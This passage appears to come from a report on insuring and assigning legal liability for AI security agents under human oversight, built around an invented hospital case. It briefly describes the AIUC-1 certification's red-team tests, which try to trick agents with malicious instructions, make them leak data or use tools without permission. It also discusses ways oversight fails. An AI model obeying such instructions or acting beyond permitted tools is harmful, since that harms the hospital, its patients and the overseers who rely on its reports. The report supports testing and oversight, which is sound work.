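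Lawyers have also begun to draft questions for application forms. Hopkins (2026), in *AI and Policy Wordings*, suggested asking who would check the AI's output, what their qualifications were and what training users would receive. The suggestions were made at an April 2026 forum of the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters in the London insurance market. These questions usefully require the hospital to name somebody, but it could answer them with a job title and a certificate, without revealing that the person works only during the day. They were also suggestions for discussion, so they don't show what insurers already ask.

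Stronger claims about the market need more proof. Insurance Business' *AI adoption is outpacing governance frameworks, Willis warns* repeats a report's claim that firms without documented AI governance now face refusals at renewal, after the professional liability market moved to explicit AI warranties or exclusions. This is hard to reconcile with Leledakis' account, or with what the research organisation RAND found, as Hinton reported in September: most insurers' policies still don't mention AI. Claims that insurers use standard "AI security riders", added clauses that would make cover depend on particular AI safeguards, are also unproved without an actual policy wording. Bowmans describes some endorsements that extend cover and some exclusions for firms that lack AI governance, but finds no standard approach.

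Competition also limits what insurers can demand. Cyber insurance prices have fallen for three years in a row, according to the broker Lockton, although insurers increasingly distinguish between customers with strong and weak security. If a hospital finds one insurer's questions about night shifts too intrusive, it may be able to buy from another insurer that doesn't ask them.

### What the AIUC-1 standard tests

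AIUC set out to combine insurance for AI agents with a technical examination. It launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, according to Fortune (2025). Its standard, AIUC-1, had 49 controls in the January 2026 version reproduced in LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, offers insurance that requires AIUC-1 certification, which involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks and other tests, according to AiNews' *ElevenLabs Introduces AI Agent Insurance for Enterprise Voice AI Deployment*.

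Schellman, the first audit firm authorised to assess the standard, explains the certification process in *What is AIUC-1* (2026). The company seeking certification first decides which agents to include. AIUC's team looks for gaps in the company's policies and safeguards, helps fix them, and then tests the agent. The testers try, for example, to trick it with malicious instructions, make it leak data or get it to use a tool without permission. An outside auditor then examines the evidence. The whole process usually takes four to eight weeks.

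The certificate lasts twelve months and stays valid only if the technical tests take place at least every three months, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*. These tests are much more frequent than a yearly questionnaire and could reveal that an update has made the agent worse. A tester might, for example, try to make an isolation agent disconnect equipment it has no permission to touch.

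The tests that AIUC lists examine the agent, not the person supervising it. Two controls in the standard deal most directly with oversight, and AIUC describes both as optional. One requires a system that flags risky outputs for human review, and the other requires a way for people to step in. Human approval before an agent uses a sensitive tool is a supplemental control, which a company can select as extra evidence. An agent could therefore pass without having an overseer. That is reasonable for an agent that can do little harm, but a pass would not show the hospital's insurer how the agent is supervised during the night shift.

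AIUC can run thousands of simulations because they don't use overseers' working time. An insurer would need the results of a seeded test to learn how well the hospital's overseers perform.

AIUC acknowledges this gap in its own advice to the Financial Stability Board, stating that a provider's certificate does not by itself show that a customer has set up and controlled the system properly. It recommends that reviewers examine the system where it is used, including how humans oversee it, and that organisations test whether staff can pause an agent. It also lists a change to human oversight among the events that should prompt a new assessment. Under that advice, the hospital should have arranged one when it let the AI act alone at night.

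Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* also questions AIUC's independence, because AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that the certificate makes possible. The company seeking certification chooses its auditor and decides which agent to submit. Zeltser compares this to credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when customers paid for ratings that turned out to be inflated. AIUC also helps its clients fix gaps, whereas an organisation that issues ISO/IEC 42001 certificates could not advise its clients on managing AI.

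AIUC's founders respond that they have a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would hurt their own insurance business. The strength of that incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears itself. Zeltser still thinks the certificate is useful evidence. He advises buyers to check which agent, tools and model versions it covers and to ask for the latest quarterly results. Documents alone can be enough to pass some safety controls, so buyers should also ask what AIUC actually tested.

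### Cover that depends on the AI's performance

Kenneally told Hinton that some AI insurance pays out for measurable failures in an AI's performance. The German reinsurer Munich Re and the Canadian company Armilla both sell cover of this general kind. Before insuring a model, they assess how well it performs and how likely it is to get worse. When Armilla launched its liability cover in 2025, one example was a chatbot whose answers fell from 95% correct to 85%.

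A similar policy could help the hospital if a faulty update reduced the share of correct isolation proposals from 98% to 93%, raising the number of wrong ones from 20 a month to 70. But the AI could stay at 98% while a tired or badly trained overseer went from catching 16 of the 20 mistakes to catching only four. The number of wrong isolations carried out would then rise from four a month to 16, with no change in the AI's measured performance. To detect this, an insurer would have to measure the AI and the overseer together.

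### When a statement proves false

In July 2022 Travelers, a large US insurer, asked a federal court in Illinois to cancel a cyber policy it had sold to International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. The manufacturer's chief executive had signed a statement about its use of multi-factor authentication, including for remote access and administrators' accounts. After criminals attacked the company with ransomware in May, Travelers investigated and alleged that the company had used multi-factor authentication only to protect its firewall, not its servers or other systems.

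Within about two months the two companies agreed to rescind the policy, treating it as if it had never existed. The manufacturer lost its cover for the ransomware attack and for any other incident under the policy. Because they settled, the court never decided whether the statement was false or whether it justified rescission, so the case is a weak legal precedent. It does show how an insurer can accept a signed statement when it sells a policy and examine it closely only after a loss.

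Under Illinois law, an insurer can cancel a policy over a false statement in the written application if the applicant intended to deceive. It can also cancel over an honest mistake if the mistake materially affected either the insurer's decision to accept the risk or the danger it took on.

Suppose the hospital group is in Illinois and its AI acts alone from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. If proposals arrive evenly around the clock, about 333 of the month's 1,000 isolations have no human approval, and about seven of those are wrong. Travelers had to work out which systems the manufacturer had protected, but the hospital's insurer could just compare the hospital's log with the words "a person approves every isolation".

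The insurer would find it harder to show that the false statement mattered. The hospital could argue that automatic isolation at night stops ransomware sooner, so the truth would have made the hospital look like a better risk. This argument is fairly strong if the claim is for ransomware damage, but much weaker if the policy also covers harm to patients whose equipment the AI disconnected. A judge would probably want to know how the insurer treats other applicants. If its underwriting guide gives a discount for human approval, the statement affected the price.

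The UK's Insurance Act 2015, which covers business insurance, has a wider range of consequences. Before buying a policy, a business must make a "fair presentation" of the risk. Its statements of fact must be substantially correct, and it must disclose important facts that its senior managers or the people arranging the insurance know or ought to know. The business is supposed to make a reasonable search for this information. A finance director who arranges insurance without asking the security team about human oversight at night has probably not made a reasonable search.

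The insurer gets a remedy only if it can show that it would otherwise have refused the policy or offered different terms. If it can also show that the hospital misled it deliberately or recklessly, it can cancel the policy, refuse every claim and keep the premium. This could easily happen if the director signed knowing that the AI acted alone at night.

If the director made an honest mistake, the outcome depends on what the insurer would have done had it known the truth:

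- If it would have refused to insure the hospital at all, it can cancel the policy and refuse all claims, but must return the premium.
- If it would have added a term, such as an exclusion for isolations that nobody approved, the policy applies as if it had contained that term.
- If it would have charged more, it can reduce claims in proportion. A hospital that paid £200,000 when the correct premium was £250,000 would receive 80% of each claim, or £2.4 million of a £3 million loss.

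Several of these adjustments can apply together. If the insurer would have raised the premium and excluded unapproved isolations, the hospital would get 80% of a ransomware claim and nothing for a scanner that the AI wrongly disconnected at 3 a.m.

The date of the change also matters. If the hospital switched on the night mode in March, its January statement was true when the director signed it. The duty of fair presentation applies before the parties agree the policy and again at renewal, but doesn't by itself require the hospital to keep its promise in between. To require human approval all year, the insurer needs a term in the policy.

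### When approval is a condition of the policy

Chubb's guide advises buyers to ask whether the payment controls that an underwriter expects, such as dual approval, "will be warranties". A warranty is a promise in the policy that something is true or will stay true. The hospital should ask the same about the controls on its AI. Under the 2015 Act, a British insurer has to write each particular promise into the policy and cannot use one general declaration to turn every answer on the application form into a warranty.

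Under English law, an insurer's liability used to end permanently when a business broke a warranty, even if the business later fixed the problem. Under the 2015 Act, the insurer is not liable for losses that happen during the breach or result from something that happened then, but its liability resumes once the breach ends.

Suppose the hospital has warranted that a person approves every isolation. If the AI disconnects a scanner at 3 a.m. without approval and a patient is harmed, the insurer can probably refuse the claim. If an overseer approves a wrong isolation at 2 p.m., the hospital can argue that it was complying with the warranty again by then. The insurer might reply that the breach continues as long as the night mode is on.

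The Act also protects a business that breaks a term if the breach could not have increased the risk of the loss that happened. This applies only if the term was meant to reduce a particular kind of risk and doesn't define what the policy covers as a whole. The theft of a laptop from a doctor's car has nothing to do with approvals, so the insurer would have to pay that claim if the policy otherwise covered it. Ransomware that the AI contained within minutes at 3 a.m. is a harder case, but the hospital could argue that waiting for a person would have made the damage worse. Businesses can agree to less favourable terms if the insurer makes them clear, so the hospital needs to read the policy as well as the Act.

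A badly chosen warranty could also make the hospital less safe. If the hospital can't afford an overseer at night, it can comply only by switching off automatic isolation, which gives an intruder until morning to spread. The insurer could instead require human approval only for isolating clinical machines, and make the hospital test every few months how quickly it can reconnect the others.

The hospital can avoid much of this trouble by describing its arrangements accurately. It could write that staff approve isolations from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m., that the AI isolates only office computers at night, and that an analyst reviews those isolations by 8 a.m. This sounds less reassuring than "a person approves every isolation", but the insurer can check each part and price the actual risk.

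### Evidence the hospital could offer

| Claim made | Proof available | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every isolation | A copy of the software's settings, and a full log that the insurer can compare with the staff rota, including nights | Whether the person looked at the evidence, and whether somebody changed the settings later |
| The overseer is competent and can say no | Training results, written authority, and interviews without a manager present | Whether the overseer can recognise the current AI's mistakes, and would reject one under pressure |
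| The overseer has time to check | Proposals per shift, response times, and the overseer's other duties | Whether the overseer used the time to check |
| The overseer catches the AI's mistakes | Results of a seeded test, including how many correct proposals the overseer rejected | Mistakes unlike the planted ones, and attacks the AI never reports |
| The AI cannot isolate operating theatre equipment by itself | The software lock's settings, and a test on a decoy that the hospital has listed as theatre equipment | Machines that are missing from the equipment list or that somebody labelled wrongly |
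| Staff quickly reverse wrong isolations | The log of reversals, and timed drills, including one at night | Wrong isolations that nobody noticed |
| The supplier's AI has an AIUC-1 certificate | The certificate's scope and the latest quarterly test results | How the hospital has set up the AI, and how well its own overseers perform |
| Nothing important has changed since the application | Records of software updates and staffing changes, and live data from the isolation log | Overseers who have gradually become less careful |

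## Who is liable when a supervised system fails?

Before an insurer sells liability cover to the hospital group, it has to consider whom the law would hold responsible for a failure. Two invented cases show how much this can vary. In the first, a missed attack, the AI closes an alert at 11 p.m. because it mistakes an intruder's login for a doctor's. By morning, ransomware has locked the hospital's records, and a patient receives a drug she is allergic to. In the second, a false alarm, the AI mistakes a scanner update for an attack at 2 p.m. The overseer approves isolating the scanner, and a stroke patient waits an extra hour for a brain scan and is left disabled. The hospital bought the software from a provider, and the overseer works for an outside firm that monitors the hospital's network.

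### Four possible defendants

Each patient's most obvious claim is against the hospital, for negligence. The patient must prove that the hospital failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. The stroke patient can point to the log entry showing when the scanner went offline, but must still prove that an earlier scan would have made a difference. A criminal locked the allergic patient's records, but a court can still hold the hospital responsible if its duty included guarding against such criminals.

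Either patient could also sue the provider for careless design or for selling a defective product. A claim against the overseer personally makes sense only for the false alarm, because in the missed attack the AI closed the alert without the overseer's involvement. The monitoring firm could be liable for the overseer's carelessness or for its own, for instance if it gave one analyst a dozen hospitals to watch.

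The hospital has losses too, such as cancelled operations and the cost of rebuilding its computers. It could claim against the provider and the monitoring firm, but its contracts with them largely determine how much it can recover.

School districts and police forces in the United States often have partial immunity from negligence claims, so a student handcuffed by police after a false gun alert may find it easier to sue the software company.

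### The Hand formula

American lawyers often explain negligence with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about an absent overseer. A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while the man in charge of it was ashore, where he had been for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the loss if it did (L), and the burden of taking precautions (B). It is negligent to leave out a precaution if

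B < P × L

where P × L is the expected loss that the precaution would prevent. Hand decided that the owner should have kept somebody aboard during working hours in daylight.

The formula resembles the hospital's own calculation of when approval pays, but a court also counts losses that the hospital would not bear itself. Suppose the AI acts alone at night and, as in the invented figures used earlier, about 33 of its night-time isolations each month involve clinical machines, 2% of those are wrong, and each wrong one costs $110,000. The expected loss is about $73,000 a month. A night overseer who caught half of the mistakes would prevent about $37,000 of this. If the overseer cost $23,000 a month, including the cost of delaying isolations that were right, the hospital would be negligent not to have one. But an overseer who caught only a quarter of the mistakes would prevent about $18,000,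 and the hospital could reasonably do without one.

Courts rarely put numbers into the formula, and juries usually hear only about "reasonable care", but the formula still shows which facts matter. Here the answer depends on the overseer's catch rate, which few hospitals will have measured.

A negligent hospital might not have to pay damages, because a patient normally has to prove that the missing precaution would more likely than not have prevented the injury. If night overseers catch exactly half of such mistakes, the patient narrowly fails to prove this, unless this mistake was easier than most to spot. So the less reliable overseers are, the harder it is to win damages from a hospital for not having one. Some US states soften this rule in medical cases by compensating patients for losing a chance of a better result.

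### Blaming the overseer

The lawyer Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, argues that laws such as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act require a person to be present without ensuring that the person can do the job. Automation bias and fading attention leave overseers least ready to act when the system fails, which is when the law relies on them. Htin's example is the 2021 crash of a Sriwijaya Air jet in Indonesia, in which the automatic throttle malfunctioned and the pilots did not monitor the engine instruments for several minutes.

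Htin concludes that a regulator who requires people to do a task they can't reliably perform is "effectively mandating a breach of duty" and setting the industry up to fail. The overseer then becomes a "liability sponge" who takes the blame for a badly designed system. For example, a social worker gets blamed for ignoring the data if they override an algorithm before a tragedy, and for the bias if they follow a biased algorithm.

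The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of a highly automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the technology and its maker, even when the operator had little control over what happened.

After a self-driving car crashed in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the person in the driver's seat with negligent homicide but decided not to charge Uber, which was testing the car. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

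The compensation came from Uber, which settled with the victim's family. In most legal systems, an employer must pay for harm that its employees negligently cause while doing their jobs. The stroke patient would therefore normally claim against the monitoring firm, which has insurance, rather than the analyst, who has modest savings. The hospital isn't usually liable for the carelessness of another firm's employee, though it may be liable for choosing a poor firm or for giving the analyst too little information.

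An employer can sometimes try to recover the money from the employee. In a 1957 English case, *Lister v Romford Ice*, a lorry driver negligently reversed into his father, who worked for the same company. The company's insurer paid the father, then sued the driver in the company's name and won. British insurers later agreed not to bring such claims unless the employee had colluded in the harm or caused it deliberately. Employers' liability therefore protects most overseers from paying damages, but not from prosecution, dismissal or public blame. The crumple zone describes those risks better than it describes who pays the victim.

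Htin's claim about an impossible duty is also too broad for ordinary negligence, which requires reasonable care, not perfect results. If most trained analysts would have approved the scanner's isolation, the overseer was not negligent, and the monitoring firm does not have to pay on the overseer's behalf. The patient could still argue that the hospital should have shown the maintenance schedule on the approval screen, or that the firm gave the overseer too much work. Evidence that nobody could do the job helps the overseer but can be very damaging to whoever designed it.

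The risk of liability is greater if a law sets a fixed result, such as stopping 90% of mistaken isolations. US courts sometimes treat the breach of a safety law as negligence in itself, so a firm could be found negligent even if its overseers did their best.

Htin also applies the Hand formula to a hospital whose AI detects tumours that doctors can't see. Htin reasons that the burden of checking such an output approaches infinity, so the formula no longer gives a useful answer. But the formula applies to any precaution, and the hospital could test the AI on old scans with known results. The argument is weaker still for security alerts, because an analyst can look up whether a technician was updating the scanner.

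Htin proposes three duties to make the standard of care clearer. First, deployers would design the overseer's job around what people can do, for instance by having the overseer record a judgement before seeing the AI's, and would train overseers on the AI's failures. Second, developers would have to show that their systems are robust. If an AI caused harm that nobody could explain, courts would presume the developer negligent unless it had followed a recognised risk-management standard. Third, both would monitor the system after release, and deployers would report serious failures and near misses to a central database, which would give later courts a better estimate of P.

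The database would fill a gap. The defence for developers who follow a standard is harder to justify, because a developer could document every step of a risk management framework and still sell software that flags routine updates as attacks.

### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) requires manufacturers to pay for certain harm caused by defective products even if they took reasonable care. Software counts as a product, including AI that customers use over the internet. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market from that date. The 1985 rules still cover older software unless an update changes it substantially.

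Only individuals, not companies, can claim. They can recover losses from death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, from damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and from the loss or corruption of data they don't use professionally. An insurer that has paid an injured person may be able to take over that person's claim.

Both patients could therefore claim if the hospital were in the EU, but the hospital could not use the directive to recover its lost income. Stolen medical records would not be enough for a claim, because the directive does not count a leak as destruction of data. A shopper ejected by guards after a false face match would need a recognised injury to claim, because discrimination or a loss of privacy doesn't count by itself.

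A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a product is meant to prevent damage, as a smoke alarm is, courts must take into account any failure to prevent it. This helps the allergic patient's claim, because the AI failed to report the attack. But people expect a smoke alarm to go off in every serious fire, and nobody has settled how many attacks a detection system may miss before it counts as defective.

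The provider might reply to the stroke patient that its manual warned of false alarms and told hospitals to have a person check each proposal. According to the directive's preamble, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer may have to foresee that a machine's user will lose concentration. A provider that relies on an overseer to approve 33 proposals a day will therefore struggle to argue that nobody could have expected the overseer to miss one.

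The provider also can't reduce what it owes the patient by showing that the overseer, the hospital or a criminal contributed to the harm. If the product was defective and caused the injury, the patient can recover the full amount from the provider, which may then claim a share from the hospital under national law. In this respect, the directive makes it much harder for a provider to shift liability onto the overseer.

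### How a patient can prove a defect

The stroke patient still has to prove the injury, the defect and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If the patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and earlier reports of false alarms. If the provider refuses, the court must presume the software was defective.

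The court must also presume a defect if the patient shows that the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use, or that it breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. A high-risk face-matching system without the logs that the AI Act requires could meet the second condition. The hospital's isolation software probably could not, because the AI Act's high-risk rules do not seem to apply to it.

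Once a court finds a defect, it must presume that the defect caused the injury if such defects typically cause injuries of that kind. This may not help the stroke patient much, because few earlier cases will have involved a security program that delayed a brain scan.

Another presumption is designed for complicated technology. If proof would still be excessively difficult after disclosure, the patient has to show only that a defect is likely, or that it is likely to have caused the injury, and doesn't have to explain how the AI works. Technical complexity alone doesn't trigger this presumption, although Htin describes it as if it did. The provider can rebut any of the presumptions. Following a risk management standard may help it argue that the product was safe, but isn't a complete defence, because a manufacturer can be liable even if it was careful.

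In many countries, a provider can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. A provider might use this defence after a completely new kind of attack. According to the law firm Covington (2025), whose survey runs to August 2026, nine countries had kept this defence in their laws or bills, while Finland's draft left it out. A provider usually can't avoid liability by arguing that the defect appeared after the sale if the provider controlled the update that caused it or the safety update that was missing.

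The directive already covers later updates, which also weakens one of Htin's objections to strict liability, the rule that a firm must pay even if it was careful. Htin thinks strict liability suits AI poorly because the systems change after release, whereas negligence law can require continuous monitoring.

The hospital could count as a manufacturer if it built the isolation software for its own use, or if it substantially modified the provider's product outside the provider's control and then put it into service. Otherwise, the directive doesn't make the hospital liable just for using the software. The monitoring firm's human service isn't a product.

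Many countries were late to implement the directive. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), by the law firm Reed Smith, reported less than four months before the deadline that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, while 12 other countries had drafts. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported on 4 December that the Austrian government had still not put a bill before parliament. A patient generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until national law implements it, so for a while the strength of a claim may depend on which country the hospital is in.

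### What remains for national law

A patient who sues the hospital or the monitoring firm must still rely on national law, usually on rules about fault. The legal blog Verfassungsblog (2025) notes that outcomes in Europe vary with each country's rules on evidence and on whether liability depends on fault, an employee's conduct or neither.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a directive to make such claims easier. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the proposal would have created a presumption that an AI system caused the damage, which defendants could rebut, and would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025.

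The withdrawn proposal would have left a large gap anyway. Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* points out that it left the definition of fault to national law, although finding anyone at fault may be the hardest problem when nobody can interpret the AI. The subject returned in October 2026, when members of the European Parliament disagreed about new liability rules. Socialists and Greens wanted AI companies to be liable for harm like other manufacturers, while a leading centre-right member said the AI Act was enough, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

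As a result, the stroke patient may have a better claim against the provider than against the hospital, even if the hospital was more careless. The disclosure rules have a similar weakness. They let the patient demand evidence from the provider being sued, but the hospital holds the approval log, and whether a third party must hand over evidence depends on national law.

Every business that profits from AI could be made strictly liable for the harm it causes. Many legal scholars favour a similar rule because negligence is hard to prove when nobody can explain an AI's decision. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could greatly increase insurance costs. A patient's health insurance may already cover the medical bills, and customers would then also pay for the provider's liability insurance through higher prices. Geistfeld thinks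 this could leave people worse off unless strict liability prevented enough injuries to justify the cost. Negligence may also be easier to prove in security than this debate suggests, because a patient doesn't need to explain how the AI works to show that the hospital left nobody on duty at night.

### California's rule against blaming the AI

California law bars a defendant who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (GovBuddy, *AB 316*). The law has applied since 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46* (2025).

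The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) reports that no defendant was known to have won with this argument when the legislature considered the bill. Its one example of an attempt is a case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay 812 Canadian dollars.

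The final version of AB 316 lets defendants dispute causation and foreseeability, and argue that another person was partly at fault. Business groups had worried that it might stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI behaved. Under the law, the hospital can't defend itself by saying that the AI acted alone at night, but it can argue that the patient's scan would have been late anyway. The patient still has to prove that the hospital was negligent.

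The law also lets the provider blame the overseer. In California, this can save the provider a lot of money, because a defendant generally has to pay only its own share of compensation for pain and suffering. If a jury awarded $1 million for this and put 70% of the fault on the monitoring firm and 30% on the provider, the provider would owe $300,000. Under the EU directive, it could owe the patient the full $1 million.

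### Legal credit for following a process

A safe harbour protects firms that can show they followed a named standard. The one in the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* is much narrower than Htin suggests by citing it as an example that protects developers from liability. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case for a breach of the Act, though licensing agencies can impose some follow-up penalties. The safe harbour can protect a firm that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially follows a recognised framework, such as the NIST guidance on managing AI risks. It doesn't protect the firm from an injured patient's negligence claim.

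The Texas law mostly prohibits deliberate misuse, such as developing AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, so neither of the hospital's failures would likely violate it. A firm also gets 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can sue. But if someone complains, the attorney general can ask a deployer to describe its oversight process and any metrics it uses to evaluate the AI's performance.

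Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 offers more protection against private lawsuits. A business can defend itself against a claim that poor security led to a breach of personal data if it proves that it had and followed a written cybersecurity programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework. The defence could help the hospital if criminals stole patients' records, but not if the AI delayed somebody's scan. It rewards the hospital for obeying a management rule, since the hospital doesn't have to show that its programme would have stopped a given share of attacks.

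California's SB 813, the law on designating independent AI auditors, is more cautious. In the text published by GovBuddy, an audit under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. Failing to comply with such a standard doesn't create liability by itself. A hospital could tell a jury that its overseers had passed an audit, and the patient could reply that the auditor never tested them on scanner updates. This seems a sensible compromise, because a seeded test gives some evidence of the quality of oversight but can't show what happened in a particular case.

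### The SAFETY Act

The US SAFETY Act of 2002 gives sellers of anti-terrorism technology much stronger protection, but requires more evidence. Congress feared that companies would keep useful products off the market because a single attack could expose them to ruinous lawsuits. A seller applies to the Department of Homeland Security, which considers, among other things, evidence that the technology is effective. If the department approves the technology, the seller must carry a stated amount of liability insurance, and its liability after a terrorist attack cannot exceed that amount.

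If the department requires $50 million of insurance and the technology fails in an attack that causes $400 million of harm, the victims together could recover no more than $50 million from the seller. They also generally can't sue the seller's customers over the technology, so a stadium that bought the product would benefit too. The department can also certify a product after a closer review of its safety and performance. Certification gives the seller a defence that can defeat such claims altogether, unless the seller deceived the department.

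This protection applies only if the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that an event was an act of terrorism. Ordinary ransomware or a false gun alert would be very unlikely to qualify. After a gunman killed dozens of people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, the resort company MGM tried to claim this protection because its security contractor held a certification. MGM settled with the victims before a court decided whether the protection applied.

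The SAFETY Act is closer to an outcome rule than the Texas or Ohio safe harbours, because the department considers whether the product works. But it makes that judgment before an attack, and a product that works in tests can fail at a site with badly placed cameras or an overworked guard. Lawmakers who wanted a similar scheme for AI security software would need evidence about how customers supervise the software, and a liability cap high enough to compensate victims.

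### How contracts move the loss

A provider and a deployer can agree how to divide much of the liability before a system fails. A liability cap limits what one company can recover from the other. An indemnity is a promise to cover another company's losses, often including claims by outsiders.

Suppose the provider's contract caps its liability at a year's fees ($200,000), and the missed attack costs the hospital $6 million. If the cap holds, the hospital can recover at most about 3% of its loss, even if it proves the provider was careless. The contract might also require the hospital to have a qualified person review every proposal, and to indemnify the provider against claims resulting from poor supervision. If the stroke patient then won $4 million from the provider, the provider could try to recover all of it from the hospital.

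The EU directive prevents a provider from using a contract to limit what it owes an injured person, but the provider may still be able to pass the cost on to a business customer. A hospital should therefore be as careful with a human oversight clause in its supplier's contract as with one in its insurance policy.

Delta Air Lines' lawsuit against CrowdStrike shows how much can depend on a liability cap. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty security software update that crashed computers around the world. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights, disrupting travel for 1.4 million passengers. It estimated its lost revenue and extra costs at $550 million, though it saved $50 million on fuel.

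Delta alleges that CrowdStrike did not properly test the update or release it in stages, and installed it without Delta's knowledge or consent, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. If this is true, Delta's staff had no chance to stop the update. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame Delta's slow recovery on its outdated computer systems and its refusal to accept help. CrowdStrike also argues that its subscription agreement authorised it to update Delta's systems, according to ch-aviation.

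In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta pursue a gross negligence claim against CrowdStrike, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). A claim of computer trespass, meaning unauthorised access to Delta's computers, also survived. Reuters reported that Delta could pursue much of its case, while Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* emphasised that the judge had dismissed other claims, including fraud and product liability.

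Courts often refuse to enforce a liability cap when the defendant was grossly negligent. In Georgia, gross negligence means failing to take the care that even an inattentive person with common sense would take. According to Gizmodo, the judge noted Delta's allegation that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the error. This would be a very strong argument under the Hand formula. A test costing $10,000 would be worth doing if it reduced the chance of a $550 million loss by more than one in 55,000, even before counting other customers' losses.

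CrowdStrike's lawyer expects Delta either to lose or to receive no more than a few million dollars, according to the Australian radio station 2LT. The case was due to proceed to the exchange of evidence and then to trial, and no verdict or settlement had come to light by early December 2026. The May 2025 ruling only allowed Delta to try to prove its allegations, so it doesn't show that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent or that the cap won't apply.

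The outage also shows that a deployer can face claims from its own customers while it is still suing its supplier. 2LT reported that Delta had to face a class action from passengers who said it had wrongly refused them full refunds. Insurance does not always cover the losses either. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports that United Airlines' cyber insurer has told a federal court it owes nothing for the outage because other companies have already compensated the airline in full.

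### Whom the oversight records help

The same record can help one party and harm another. The hospital's log could prove that the overseer checked the evidence carefully, or that managers ignored months of warnings. If the overseer had emailed a manager in March to report that scanner updates were causing false alarms, and nobody had acted, the email would help the overseer and the patient but seriously harm the organisation.

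| Party | Evidence that could help | Evidence that could harm |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer | Earlier warnings to a manager, or a false summary from the AI on the approval screen | An approval after two seconds, with the maintenance schedule unopened |
| Monitoring firm | Good results from recent seeded tests, including night shifts | A rota that gave one analyst too many hospitals to watch |
| Hospital | Prompt action after earlier false alarms, and a successful reconnection drill | Emails showing that managers knew about the problem and decided not to pay for a solution |
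| Provider | Proof that the hospital switched off a safeguard or ignored its instructions | Reports of the same fault from other hospitals before the accident |
| Injured patient | A precise record of who knew what, and when | Proof that the scan would have been late anyway |

A hospital might conclude that not testing its overseers is legally safer, because a bad result could be used against it in court. If a test with planted mistakes in May found that overseers missed 40% of them and the hospital changed nothing, a patient injured in September could show that the hospital knew about the danger. Without a test, the patient would have to prove that a reasonable hospital would have found out.

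But a hospital that tests its overseers can also fix the problems it finds and prove that it fixed them. US federal courts generally don't allow a patient to use improvements made after an accident as proof of earlier negligence, although that rule doesn't exclude a bad test result from before the accident. Deleting the records is risky because a court may penalise a party that destroys evidence when it expects a lawsuit. Under the EU directive, courts presume that a product was defective if its provider fails to disclose relevant evidence.

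## Can insurers do the work of regulators?

A hospital group may avoid testing the people who oversee its AI because a patient's lawyer could use a bad result against it. An insurer can give it a reason to test by charging less after a good result. Insurers can also set conditions and carry out inspections, much as a regulator does. But scholars disagree about how often these measures make customers safer, and in 2026 many insurers were securing the right not to cover AI losses at all.

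### How insurance could improve oversight

In the figures used earlier, the hospital's AI wrongly proposes isolating two clinical machines a month, and each wrong isolation costs $110,000. If the overseer catches half of these mistakes, the rest cost $1.32 million a year. If the overseer catches 80%, the rest cost $528,000. An insurer that paid for all of these losses could cut the annual premium by up to $792,000 for the better overseer without being worse off. The discount would give the hospital a strong reason to improve its oversight, and no official would have to decide what catch rate to require. But the insurer has to trust the catch rate, so the discount should depend on a seeded test rather than a written policy.

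Insurers can also inspect the organizations they cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports that American Nuclear Insurers, which covers US nuclear power stations, employs nuclear engineers, regularly inspects plants and bases each plant's premium partly on the results. A hospital's insurer could similarly send somebody to run a drill at 3 a.m.

An insurer can also learn from many customers. If it covered 200 hospital groups like this one, it might see only 10 to 20 serious breaches a year. But each group's AI makes 20 wrong isolation proposals a month, counting office computers as well as clinical machines, so the 200 groups would produce 48,000 a year. If the hospitals shared those records, the insurer could discover that overseers across the groups were approving false alarms from one make of scanner, and warn all 200.

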